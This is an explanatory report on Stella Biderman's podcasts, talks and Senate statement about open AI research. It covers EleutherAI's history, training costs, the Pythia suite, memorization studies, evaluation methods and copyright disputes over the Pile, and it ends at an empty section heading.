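# Stella Biderman's interviews, podcasts and talks on open AI research

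## Who is Stella Biderman, and where has Biderman spoken about open AI research?

Stella Biderman is a mathematician and AI researcher who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains language models (programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next) and publishes them for others to study. Biderman has argued for several years, in podcasts, conference talks, press interviews and one statement to the US Senate, that people outside the large AI companies need to be able to examine these systems. On Bluesky, Biderman (2025) described the job as making sure that OpenAI and its rivals "aren't the only people who are able to study large scale AI systems".

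### EleutherAI and Biderman's place in it

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the group-chat service Discord. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started it under the name LibreAI and renamed it within the month, after the Greek word for liberty. They were responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that spring but not released. In The Changelog's podcast episode *ANTHOLOGY — Open source AI* (2023), Biderman recalled that outsiders could not yet even pay to use GPT-3, so the group decided to try training its own model and learn something along the way. In October 2023, Biderman told the Senate in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release the model had stifled research on what such models can do, where they fail and what biases they have.

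EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020. It then released GPT-Neo in March 2021, with up to 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), GPT-J in June 2021, with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, with 20 billion. These were the same type of model as GPT-3, but EleutherAI never matched its size of 175 billion parameters.

Biderman told the Senate that all three models had been the largest open source language model in the world when they came out. Five months earlier, on The Changelog, Biderman had made the narrower claim that GPT-J was the largest open model of the GPT-3 type, and that only the 20-billion-parameter model was the largest of any type. The narrower claim is safer to repeat because Google was also releasing models of a related but different design in those years.

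EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023, led by Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. By then several companies were releasing language models, and the new institute shifted its focus from building large models towards understanding why they behave as they do. Because the change in legal form was recent, descriptions from that spring differ. In May 2023 Biderman described a newly formed nonprofit with about ten full-time employees and many volunteers, while podcast notes from the same month describe "a grassroots collective".

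Biderman joined EleutherAI while working at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, and was not one of EleutherAI's three founders. According to *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (2023), Booz Allen's own profile of Biderman, Biderman joined the firm as a data scientist after studying mathematics and philosophy, followed language models as a hobby, and persuaded managers in 2020 that GPT-3 made them worth studying on paid time. The firm then let Biderman do EleutherAI research during working hours. In 2023 Biderman was both a lead scientist at Booz Allen and the executive director of EleutherAI, and conference programmes from that spring list both jobs.

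Biderman currently holds a post at EleutherAI but may no longer hold one at Booz Allen. A 2024 speaker biography lists only EleutherAI, while *Stella Biderman*, an undated author page from the technical book publisher Manning, still lists both. There is no known announcement of Biderman leaving Booz Allen.

### What "open" means here

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. These are set mostly during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves during this process. *Stella Biderman*, a profile in the Mozilla foundation's Rise25 series, reports that Pythia, EleutherAI's set of models for research, has more than 140 checkpoints.

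An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the final weights. Anyone can download, run and alter it within the limits of its license, but the developer may keep the training text, code and earlier checkpoints secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, all under licenses that allow free use.

Many uses, such as running a chatbot on a private server, require little more than the model's weights, but some research questions can't be answered without the training data. One example is memorization, when a model exactly reproduces long passages from its training data. Researchers can check whether a model copied a paragraph by searching for it in the training data, but with only the weights they have to guess. Biderman made the same point to the Senate about writers, who can check whether their work is in EleutherAI's training data because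 it is available for inspection.

Biderman usually says "open source", and the phrase does not exactly match either term. On The Changelog in 2023, Biderman objected to Meta calling its models open source while its licenses forbade commercial use. The objection in the Senate statement is to companies that release final models openly but withhold essential details of the training. In July 2025 Biderman posted a list of models that had held the title of most powerful open source language model. The list ended with DeepSeek-R1, which is an open-weight model by the stricter definition, because its Chinese developer had published the weights under a permissive license but not the training data. When Biderman calls something open source, the point may be permission to use the model or the ability to see how its developer made it, so the context is worth checking.

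EleutherAI has itself had trouble meeting the stricter definition. The Pile was public and well documented, but it contained copyrighted books and YouTube subtitles that nobody had licensed for free use. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, made only of text licensed for such use.

A few other terms come up throughout Biderman's talks. An evaluation harness is software that runs the same tests in the same way on different models so that their scores can be compared. Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before pretraining so that the model does not learn it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the term refers to different models in a 2023 interview than in a 2026 one.

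### The appearances, 2021 to 2026

The main recordings come from the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2026, with a scatter of conference talks between them.

- 2 April 2021. The Interference Podcast published "Talk with Stella Biderman on The Pile, GPT-Neo and MTG" on YouTube, less than two weeks after EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo. (MTG is the card game Magic: The Gathering.)

- 4 May 2023. Gradient Dissent is a podcast from Weights & Biases, a company that sells software to people who train models, and its audience is mostly such people. In a 57-minute episode, Biewald (2023), in *How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs*, asked about EleutherAI's origins, the choice between models, the hardware for training them, memorization and public access. They also discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust a model.

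- 10–12 May 2023. Biderman gave a keynote on generative AI at the Open Source Summit North America in Vancouver. The Linux Foundation (2023), which organizes the event, described an audience of software developers, technologists and community leaders, few of whom would have been AI researchers. A biography for the talk, in The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Summit North America*, says that Biderman's interest had lately moved from making models available to understanding how they work and which engineering decisions make them behave well.

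- 24 May 2023. The Changelog, a podcast for programmers, recorded its episode 541 in the corridors of the same summit. Biderman is the last of three guests and has about twenty minutes. The guest just before, from the software company Databricks, had been promoting Dolly 2.0, a model that Databricks had made by further training one of EleutherAI's; Biderman opened by pointing this out, and then asked open source programmers to help AI researchers with maintenance, licensing and regulation.

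- Later in 2023. Biderman's *Keynote* at the PyTorch Conference, a meeting for users of a widely used programming library for AI, had the subtitle "Building an Interoperable Ecosystem for Generative AI". It was for newcomers from industry and covered the free resources that more than a dozen organizations offered them.

- 24 October 2023. Biderman took part in the second of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, which, as FedScoop (2023) reported, met behind closed doors and dealt largely with federal research funding. The participants in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, include the investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr and the president of the NAACP, Derrick Johnson. Biderman's written statement asks for public computing resources and for clear law on copyright and training data.

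- 2024. At a workshop on the theory of learning at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, Biderman, in *When is theory useful in practice?*, addressed theorists. The subject was why good theoretical research so often fails to help the people who train models, and how to plan it so that it does.

- 18 July 2025. An ICML workshop on open source development invited Biderman, in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, to speak for half an hour on how to test models so that others can repeat the result. A panel followed, where according to ICML's *Panel discussion* (2025) the other members were Evan Shelhamer, Matthew Johnson and Tri Dao.

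- 14 August 2025. *Fortune* ran an article on Deep Ignorance, a study of data filtering by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its reporter had interviewed Biderman and thanked Biderman publicly the next day. This is the press interview that bears most directly on whether open models are dangerous.

- 7 July 2026. ICML gave a fifteen-minute slot to a paper with Biderman as its first author. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers spend too much effort examining finished models and too little on how training produced them.

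- August 2026. Biderman was a guest on The Information Bottleneck, where two AI researchers, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, interview others in the field. The known remarks concern frontier models, cybersecurity, democracy and the export of technology.

Biderman had raised concerns behind the 2026 paper years earlier, complaining on The Changelog in 2023 that most research into how models work treated them as finished objects. In October 2025 Biderman asked readers on Bluesky for examples of papers that tried to make AI research a scientific field, and had apparently not found many. The paper proposes three stages for such a science: predict how a model will turn out from early signs in its training, intervene when training goes wrong, and finally design training that yields the properties the developer wants. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website describes procedures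 that "guarantee" those properties, but the June 2026 version describes procedures that only produce them more reliably. ICML's programme for the session, *Oral 1E Understanding*, lists all six authors but does not identify the speaker.

### How good the record is

The Changelog published the only full transcript that has surfaced of a podcast interview with Biderman. It has the usual transcription errors. At one point Biderman seems to praise Pythia for having checkpoints "that are safe", but the word was almost certainly "saved".

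The Senate statement is also complete, but Biderman wrote it in advance for legislators and used it to ask them for money. That may be why its claim about EleutherAI's record-breaking models is broader than the one Biderman made aloud in Vancouver.

For most of the other appearances, Biderman's words are available only in recordings. Weights & Biases' *Stella Biderman*, the producer's own page for the Gradient Dissent episode, has the same ten lines of topics as the podcast directories. For the Interference Podcast, only a title and a date are available. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Summit North America* (2023) refers visitors to a YouTube channel for the Vancouver sessions, and the organizers' written recap, The Linux Foundation's *At Open Source Summit North America, community strength lit up Vancouver* (2023), calls the keynote "engaging" without reporting its content. The entry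 for the 2025 talk on evaluation still has "TBD" in place of an abstract. These sources establish that Biderman spoke, and roughly on what topics, but they don't support attributing any particular opinion to Biderman.

Biderman's most recent long interview, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, is apparently also the one where Biderman said most about danger, but no official episode page or transcript has turned up. The podcast's feed, from Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025), confirms who the hosts are, but the available copy dates from 30 June 2026, before the episode. The only remaining source is *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck, EleutherAI, Open Source, AI Safety* (2026), a third party's web page with nine separate sentences from the interview, without the questions or Biderman's surrounding remarks.

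That page also has fourteen quotations from the Changelog interview, and all of them match the transcript word for word, even where the transcript drops "models" from "large language models". This is decent evidence that whoever compiled the page copies accurately, so the nine sentences from 2026 are probably close to what Biderman said. The page's dates are less reliable. It puts the Changelog episode in June 2023, but The Changelog's *Stella Biderman* dates it to 24 May, so "August 2026" could also be off by some weeks.

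The larger problem is that the quotations lose their context. One of the fourteen reads "In a sense, we got really lucky, because it wasn't that dangerous". In the transcript, Biderman is talking about GPT-3 and the rush to build larger models after it, and goes on to say that somebody will probably develop something dangerous one day and that researchers should be ready. Without that context, the quotation could be read as a judgment on AI in general. In one of the sentences from 2026, Biderman says flatly that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models. Biderman may have meant this without qualification, or may have qualified it immediately afterward.

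## How does Biderman think AI research should be organized and paid for?

Biderman thinks that far more institutions should train large language models, because otherwise only the staff of a few companies can find out how such models come to behave as they do. Biderman made this case most fully to The Changelog in May 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

- In the summer of 2020, models like GPT-3 looked likely to become central to AI. Anyone who hoped to do meaningful work in the field would need to know how they worked, and so would need to experiment on them.
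- Outsiders could not experiment on GPT-3, which OpenAI was keeping to itself.
- They could train a similar model of their own. This costs too much for one person, but Biderman thought that thousands of companies and dozens of universities could afford it.
- For about two years almost none of them did. If they had the money, something else was missing, and Biderman called it "political will".

Biderman thinks the will was missing because computer scientists had grown used to running experiments on a laptop, and had come to see the cost of one as a reasonable amount to spend on a paper. Biderman did not object to cheap research, which lets almost anyone take part. But a few hundred thousand dollars seems far too much by comparison, even to an institution that could find the money.

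### What the models cost

The argument depends on its third step, and Biderman backed that step with figures from EleutherAI's own models.

| Model | Biderman's estimate | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | No figure given | Google, from spare capacity, over two and a half months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | About $350,000, had EleutherAI paid | Donors |
| Largest Pythia model | About $200,000 for one training run | Not stated |
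| All 28 Pythia models | Under $800,000 | Not stated |

Biderman, estimating aloud, said that EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on 120 of Nvidia's A100 chips "for a couple of weeks", which is about 40,000 hours of chip time. That works out at $5 an hour if the two weeks covered only the largest model, and $20 an hour if they covered the whole suite. Only the first is a believable rental price for 2023, so Biderman was probably referring to a single run.

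The figures also cover only computing, not salaries, failed attempts or the work of assembling the training data, much of which volunteers did for free. A university that wanted to copy EleutherAI would have to pay for at least some of this. Ten full-time researchers could easily cost more in a year than the computing for Pythia.

EleutherAI paid nothing for the computing to train GPT-J because of a Google programme called the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Google keeps a cluster of computers for research and doesn't always use all of it. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers can apply to run their own jobs on the idle part, but Google may interrupt them when it wants the machines back. GPT-J was about four times the size of the previous largest open model of its type, and Databricks later built the first version of Dolly on it.

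These numbers support the claim that a rich university or a medium-sized company could have trained a model like GPT-NeoX. They are weaker evidence about how to fund research, because EleutherAI did not pay for the computing used to train GPT-J or GPT-NeoX.

### Working in public, on donations

Biderman told The Changelog that EleutherAI was spread around the world and did its research "in a public Discord", where anyone could read along, ask questions or join one of about a dozen projects. Its ten or so employees worked there with volunteers, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind also dropped in. When somebody posted an interesting paper and asked about it, people often replied by tagging the person who wrote it.

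This arrangement has let a small institute take on projects that companies were neglecting. For example, Biderman said nearly all of the 100 largest language models worked in English or Chinese, so EleutherAI had trained several Korean models and was working on Indic and Romance languages. It had also helped a group of academics scale up OpenFold, an open reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaFold system for modelling proteins.

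At the Vancouver summit, Biderman appealed to open source programmers for help because they had been working for years or decades on the problems that AI developers were now struggling with. Much of the work needed no knowledge of AI. She said that many people in AI were "a little too proud to ask for help from non-AI people", and called this a systemic problem.

Open source veterans did get involved in licensing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, began discussing a definition for AI in 2023. To meet it, developers must now describe their training data in some detail. Few have complied. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required data recipe. Biderman was probably right that AI needed this expertise, but the experts can't make companies follow their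 advice.

Biderman named Google, Stability AI, Hugging Face and CoreWeave as EleutherAI's biggest sponsors in 2023, and said it was applying for grants, mostly from the US government. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, August 2023), a critique of open AI, also lists the computing company Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, as sponsors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study the inner workings of models at EleutherAI and hire others to help.

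EleutherAI remains small for its field. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, an entry in a commercial directory of nonprofits, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but does not give the year. If the revenue figure is about right, the Belrose grant alone could be nearly a quarter of a year's income. No headcount more recent than 2023 was found.

In August 2026, on The Information Bottleneck, Biderman admitted to trying to brag about EleutherAI's nonprofit status, because such a status is "vanishingly rare". The only known source for the remark, *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck, EleutherAI, Open Source, AI Safety*, quotes it without its context, so it is hard to tell what Biderman was comparing EleutherAI with. The remark is fair if the comparison was with well-known developers of language models in general. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit and then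 set up a profit-making company. Nonprofits are more common among developers of fully open models. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists four examples of such developers, including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, a much larger nonprofit.

### What has changed since 2023

The Allen Institute's budget gives some idea of what serious work on open models now costs. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, lists its 2024 spending as $145 million, about fifty times EleutherAI's listed revenue. The institute also does other research, so not all of that went to training models, but very few university departments could afford even a tenth of the total.

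The cost of a single frontier training run in 2026 is harder to estimate because companies seldom publish it, but model size gives a rough indication. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, while Amazon's Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that came out on 1 December 2026, has about a trillion, according to Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*. Fifty times the parameters needn't mean fifty times the cost, since many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step. But developers now also train on far more text, which raises the cost. Even in August 2023, Widder and colleagues noted that Google had reportedly trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least twelve times as many as EleutherAI had used for Pythia.

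Biderman's 2023 claim about dozens of universities was reasonable for a model like GPT-NeoX but is almost certainly false for a frontier model today. However, Biderman was talking about the kind of models EleutherAI had trained, and was already saying then that several companies had started to release their own.

Those companies now lead the field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The strongest American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, close to the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.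 The lag has gone up and down over those two years rather than growing steadily.

Other measurements put open models slightly further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. If so, indexes built on public tests overstate how good open models are. Raschka points out that closed labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The gap is therefore probably somewhat wider than the three months for Kimi, but it is very unlikely to be years.

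This required commercial interest. In Lambert's account, Nvidia and Amazon both make AI chips and want good models to be cheap and plentiful, and Amazon's customers want a model that they can control without depending on China. Amazon attached a revenue-sharing license and an acceptable use policy to Ergo, so Ergo is not open source in the sense that Biderman defended against Meta in 2023. Lambert doesn't know whether revenue sharing earns these companies enough to keep them releasing models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay on the same site, likewise treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. Researchers who use these releases therefore depend on business plans that could change within a year.

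Much of the research Biderman wanted to make possible doesn't need a frontier model. In 2023 Biderman was using Pythia to study why models memorize some passages and not others. According to Mozilla's Rise25 profile of Biderman, Pythia has let people with little computing power study how models learn and what happens inside them. Small models suit this work because a researcher can change one thing, train again and compare. A result from a small model may not hold for a much larger one, but researchers can at least train several sizes on the same data to see whether an effect grows or fades with size.

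Other questions do need a very capable model, such as how a system behaves when it works alone for hours on software. Outsiders can investigate some of these by downloading Kimi or Ergo, but they can't trace what they find back to the training data or retrain a model of that size with one thing changed. Controlled experiments on training at the frontier are still possible only inside the companies, which is close to the situation Biderman complained about in 2020.

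### Dependence on large companies

EleutherAI could train its models cheaply because companies gave it computers, and Widder and colleagues think that dependence of this kind undermines much of what people hope for from open AI. They call EleutherAI's system arguably the most open of all, so their objection applies even where a developer publishes everything. It goes through what a developer needs:

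- Software. Most researchers use PyTorch, which Meta created and still helps to fund. Three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta in 2023 and the fourth used to. Most training also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which works only with Nvidia's chips.
- Computing. Open projects usually rent it from large technology companies, and so do most publicly funded ones. The exception that the paper gives is Jean Zay, a supercomputer belonging to the French state, on which the BigScience project trained a model called BLOOM.
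- Deployment. Publishing a model doesn't make it cheap to run for large numbers of users, and over time this can cost more than the training did.

The companies also gain from other people's openness. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that wide use of PyTorch made it easier for Meta to build outside developers' work into its products. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a fairer distribution of power in AI, since only those who can afford to train a model from scratch make the decisions that shape it.

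Biderman's main point still holds, because the paper accepts that fully open models let outsiders examine and audit AI systems, which is most of what Biderman was asking for in 2023. The claim about political will is weaker. Google could have taken back its spare machines at any time, and EleutherAI could not then have produced GPT-J, however determined it was. Biderman seems to have recognized the problem, since the statement to the Senate two months after the paper appeared asked for public computing resources.

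Neither Biderman nor EleutherAI is known to have replied to the paper. The closest thing to a reply is Baack's talk *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, which draws on a meeting of more than 30 dataset builders that Mozilla and EleutherAI organized together. Baack accepts that open projects depend on the companies' tools, but argues that this also helps researchers. Because open and closed developers use the same tools and similar data, open models resemble closed ones, and researchers can study the open ones to learn where people make the important decisions in both. EleutherAI's Pile, for example, imitated the data behind GPT-3. However, outsiders can't easily check the resemblance. The companies publish much less about their methods than they used to, so researchers increasingly have to trust that an open model is a good stand-in for a closed one.

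Public money is the more direct answer. Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, responded to the paper with *AI and the Commons* (2024), which agrees that openness is not a complete solution and calls for investment in public digital infrastructure. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has since done something similar, training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code. That is close to what Biderman asked the Senate to pay for. Public supercomputers free researchers from having to ask companies for spare machines, though governments still have to buy the chips from a supplier.

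## Why does Biderman want training data and evaluation methods to be public?

Biderman's main reason is scientific, since nobody can explain how a model came to behave as it does without knowing what text it trained on and when. Few researchers had that information in 2023. Biderman told The Changelog that very few developers released checkpoints, many released a model without its data, and those who published data often left out the order in which the model saw it.

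### Pythia

EleutherAI designed Pythia to fill these gaps. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and two versions of each. One version trained on the Pile and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. (The 28 models in Biderman's cost estimate probably include earlier versions.) The suite has several unusual features:

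- Within each version, every model trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in total. Meta's OPT models, which also came in many sizes, differed from each other in data order and sometimes in architecture.
- EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, when a model changes fastest, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart.
- A published tool reconstructs the exact batch of text that the models processed at each step.
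- Anyone who loads a checkpoint and resumes training with EleutherAI's code should end up, according to Biderman, with exactly the same final model.

If a finished model reproduces a paragraph from a website, a researcher can look up the training step at which the paragraph appeared, test the checkpoints from just before and after it, and see whether the smaller models reproduce it too.

Exact resumption also lets researchers change one thing while keeping everything else the same. In one test, the Pythia team retrained four of the models from a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. All four then linked jobs to the stereotypical gender less often, and the largest (6.9 billion parameters) moved to the opposite bias. General language ability hardly suffered. The two bias tests were not designed for this type of model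 and one gave noisy results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the original and retrained models differed only in the pronouns, while models from different developers always differ in more than one way.

### Predicting what a model will memorize

The team also found that memorized passages were spread evenly through the training data, contrary to its theory that a model memorizes more of what it sees late in training. This is slightly at odds with Biderman's remark to The Changelog a month later that the order of the data "matters a lot". Order may well affect other behaviour, and researchers need to know it to reproduce a training run, but Biderman's own evidence suggested that it didn't matter for memorization.

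In a second, more practical paper, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied whether an engineer who knows that the training data contains a few sensitive records can use a trial run that uses little compute to tell if the full model will memorize them. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training passage and let it continue with whichever token it rated most likely. They counted the passage as memorized if the next 32 tokens all matched the original. They then checked how well memorization in smaller models, and in partly trained copies of the 12-billion-parameter model, predicted what the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model would memorize.

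| Predictor | Of the passages it memorized, share that the final 12B model also memorized (precision) | Of the passages the final 12B model memorized, share that it caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model, 16% through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B model, 58% through training | 91.1% | 71.1% |
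| 12B model, 86% through training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The engineer mostly cares about the last column, since a missed record could leak. If a small model has memorized a record, the large one probably will too, but a small model that hasn't memorized it is only weak evidence that the large one won't. The predictors with good recall need most of the compute of the full training run. The result was therefore largely negative, and Biderman and colleagues recommended against relying on small models to predict what a large one will memorize.

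An earlier draft was more optimistic because an error in the analysis code had inflated the recall of the unfinished copies. The corrected paper thanks three readers for finding errors in its results. EleutherAI had shared drafts on its public Discord server, so this is a modest example of openness improving research. The abstract on EleutherAI's website still says that unfinished copies predict better than smaller finished models, a claim that probably comes from the uncorrected draft. But in the table, the finished 6.9B model does better than the 12B model 58% of the way through training, which takes about the same computing.

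The paper didn't analyze what the memorized passages contained, so it didn't explain why models memorize some strings and not others. No other suite had the data and checkpoints needed to check the result on another developer's models.

### Meta's licenses

Biderman told The Changelog that Meta's description of its models as open source was "just not actually correct", because the licenses prohibited commercial use. Biderman is right by the usual definition of open source software, which doesn't allow restrictions on the field of use. Under the first LLaMA model's license, a university could study the model but a company couldn't build a product on it.

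Meta relaxed this two months later. The license for Llama 2 allowed most commercial use, though the largest companies still had to ask for permission and nobody could use its output to improve a competing model. But Meta disclosed less about the training data than it had for the first LLaMA, which made Llama 2 less open for the research Biderman wanted to do. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), a paper from Mozilla and EleutherAI, uses the first LLaMA as an example of the openness that companies have since abandoned.

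### One question, several scores

Public data doesn't help much if researchers can't agree on how well a model performs. Biderman told The Changelog that EleutherAI built its evaluation harness because "everyone runs their evaluations a little differently".

Language models are hard to evaluate partly because a correct answer can take many forms. Biderman and 29 co-authors discuss this problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which shares its title with Biderman's 2025 talk. The best software for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is itself a language model, the kind of system being tested. Many testers avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but even these leave room for interpretation.

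One question in MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is A. A tester can show the model all four options and compare how likely it is to continue with "A", "B", "C" or "D". Or the tester can compare how likely the model is to produce the full text of each answer, by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. These totals are negative, and the option with the total closest to zero counts as the model's answer. Each token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so some testers divide by the number of tokens. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

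| Answer | Probability of the letter | Total for the full text | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.22 | −14.0 (10 tokens) | **−1.4** |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | **0.31** | **−10.8** (6 tokens) | −1.8 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.25 | −12.0 (4 tokens) | −3.0 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.12 | −20.0 (8 tokens) | −2.5 |

The same model gets the question wrong by the first two methods and right by the third.

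This caused confusion in 2023, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA scored far below the figure in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU: the code from the test's creators, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness. The creators' code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM marked the model wrong if its most likely next token wasn't the right letter. The harness scored the letter together with the full answer.

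| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B on two of the three programs but lost on EleutherAI's, so a shared tool doesn't guarantee a sensible method. The cause was easy to find because all three programs were public, and volunteers soon changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original.

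No evaluation method suits every model. Biderman and co-authors found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on an easy science test when they left the options out of the question and scored the text of each answer. When they listed the options and scored the letters, it got 26.5%, about what guessing would give. On a harder version of the test, Mistral-7B did much better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for answer text. They write that if letters had been the standard when EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI might have concluded that the Pile was "garbage" and wasted a lot of staff and computing time on fixing the wrong thing.

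Developers can also exploit this freedom. *Lessons from the Trenches* says that evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements". Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes companies for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts. Its example is the announcement of Gemini Ultra, in which Google compared Gemini's score from one prompting method with GPT-4's score from another.

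The paper mostly recommends that researchers show how they produced their scores. They should publish their evaluation code, or at least the exact prompts, and say how much effort went into tuning those prompts. They should release the model's answers so that others can rescore them, read a sample of the answers before trusting the score, and report the score's uncertainty. They should also rerun rival models themselves instead of copying numbers from other papers. Rerunning is often impossible with closed models, because many companies don't give outsiders the token probabilities that these tests need.

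When the people who train models agree on a procedure for running a test, the harness uses it by default, even if the test's creators do something different in their official code. Biderman and co-authors admit that this is partly because trainers are harder to persuade and have more power in the field. The choice is practical, but it gives the developers who benefit most from tests that make their models look good a large say in how everyone runs them.

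The harness has since become a standard tool. According to its PyPI download page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, it includes more than 60 academic tests and has been used in hundreds of papers and internally by Nvidia, Cohere and others. An update in July 2025 lets testers remove a model's written reasoning before scoring its answer. In a preview of version 0.5, a named setting lets users switch between letters and full text with one word, so those who use the harness can't easily overlook the difference that confused people in 2023. Multiple-choice tests also matter less now, since the strongest models get nearly everything on MMLU right.

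### The Pile and its critics

Publishing training data also lets the data's owners see what a developer took. The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and went offline under pressure from rights holders, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*. In July 2024, reporters at Proof News and *Wired* found that the Pile also contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. Some of the videos' creators called this theft.

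Lawsuits followed the disclosures. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA named Books3 as a source, and authors relied on this when they sued Meta in July 2023. That October another group, including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, sued several companies and EleutherAI over Books3, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case. In August 2024 authors sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained on pirated books, including those in the Pile.

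Biderman thinks lawsuits over training data have mainly made companies more secretive. Biderman wrote on Hugging Face's blog on 6 June 2025 that the lawsuits "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but had "drastically decreased" transparency, as TechCrunch reported in *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*. Researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that they couldn't release work on training data because of lawsuits.

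The history of LLaMA and Books3 makes this claim believable, since Meta's openness about its training data gave the writers who sued it their evidence. But Biderman bases the claim on private conversations, and companies had other reasons for secrecy. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, before most of these suits, citing competition and safety. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information, because courts can order them to hand over internal records.

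Rights holders also have a strong case. They never agreed to the use of their work, and nobody paid them. Publishing a dataset, unlike training on it in secret, gives complete copies of the books to anyone who wants them. The scientific value of the Pile doesn't remove that objection.

US courts have so far ruled partly for AI companies and partly for rights holders. Crowell & Moring's *AI companies prevail in path breaking decisions on fair use* (2025), a law firm's summary, covers two rulings from June 2025 in favour of Anthropic and Meta on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The firm says the courts left open how to weigh harm to the market for the original works. The judge in the Anthropic case also held that fair use didn't cover keeping a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Copyright Alliance's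 *ICYMI*, from a group that represents rights holders, quotes the judge in the Meta case, who found it "hard to imagine" that fair use could cover using books to build a hugely profitable product that floods the market with competing works. Meta won largely because the authors suing it had argued their case badly.

### Data that nobody has to hide

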